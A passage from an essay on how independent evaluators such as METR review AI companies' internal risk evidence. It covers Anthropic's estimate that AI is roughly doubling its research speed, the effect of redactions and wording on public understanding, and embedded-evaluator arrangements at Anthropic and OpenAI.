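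Small differences in wording can matter too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic estimated it at just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

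This affected how METR interpreted Anthropic's warning signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November together with a longer study of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised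 by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might increase the risk METR was studying. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

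Readers are in a harder position than the Glasgow physicists who visited Moscow, because they have to trust what someone else saw first-hand. They can at least see how uncertain one part of the evidence is. Bot Mutiny reports that different ways of analysing Anthropic's benchmark scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

### Evaluators inside the companies

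Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people received company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

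OpenAI described similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and agreed a scope with each. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part |
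| METR's team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require redactions, but not veto |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. The evaluators in the November study had seen far more, and Anthropic removed much more from what they published, so the public got a better-informed judgement with less of the evidence behind it.

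It helps when evaluators can say what is missing, because otherwise readers couldn't tell a minor deletion from the removal of the main argument. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR similarly states that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, summarises Anthropic's case and redactions before giving METR's own assessment.

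These arrangements rely heavily on METR's judgement. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it received free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. The lack of payment reduces one conflict of interest. But METR also works inside OpenAI, so if its staff tend to overlook a certain kind of problem, they may overlook it at both companies.

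EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A company could let a second team examine the same confidential evidence and write down its conclusions before seeing the first team's. Both teams could then publish their estimates and say how far they disagreed, without revealing the evidence. Readers would still have to trust the company to show both teams everything relevant, but they would no longer depend on one team's interpretation.
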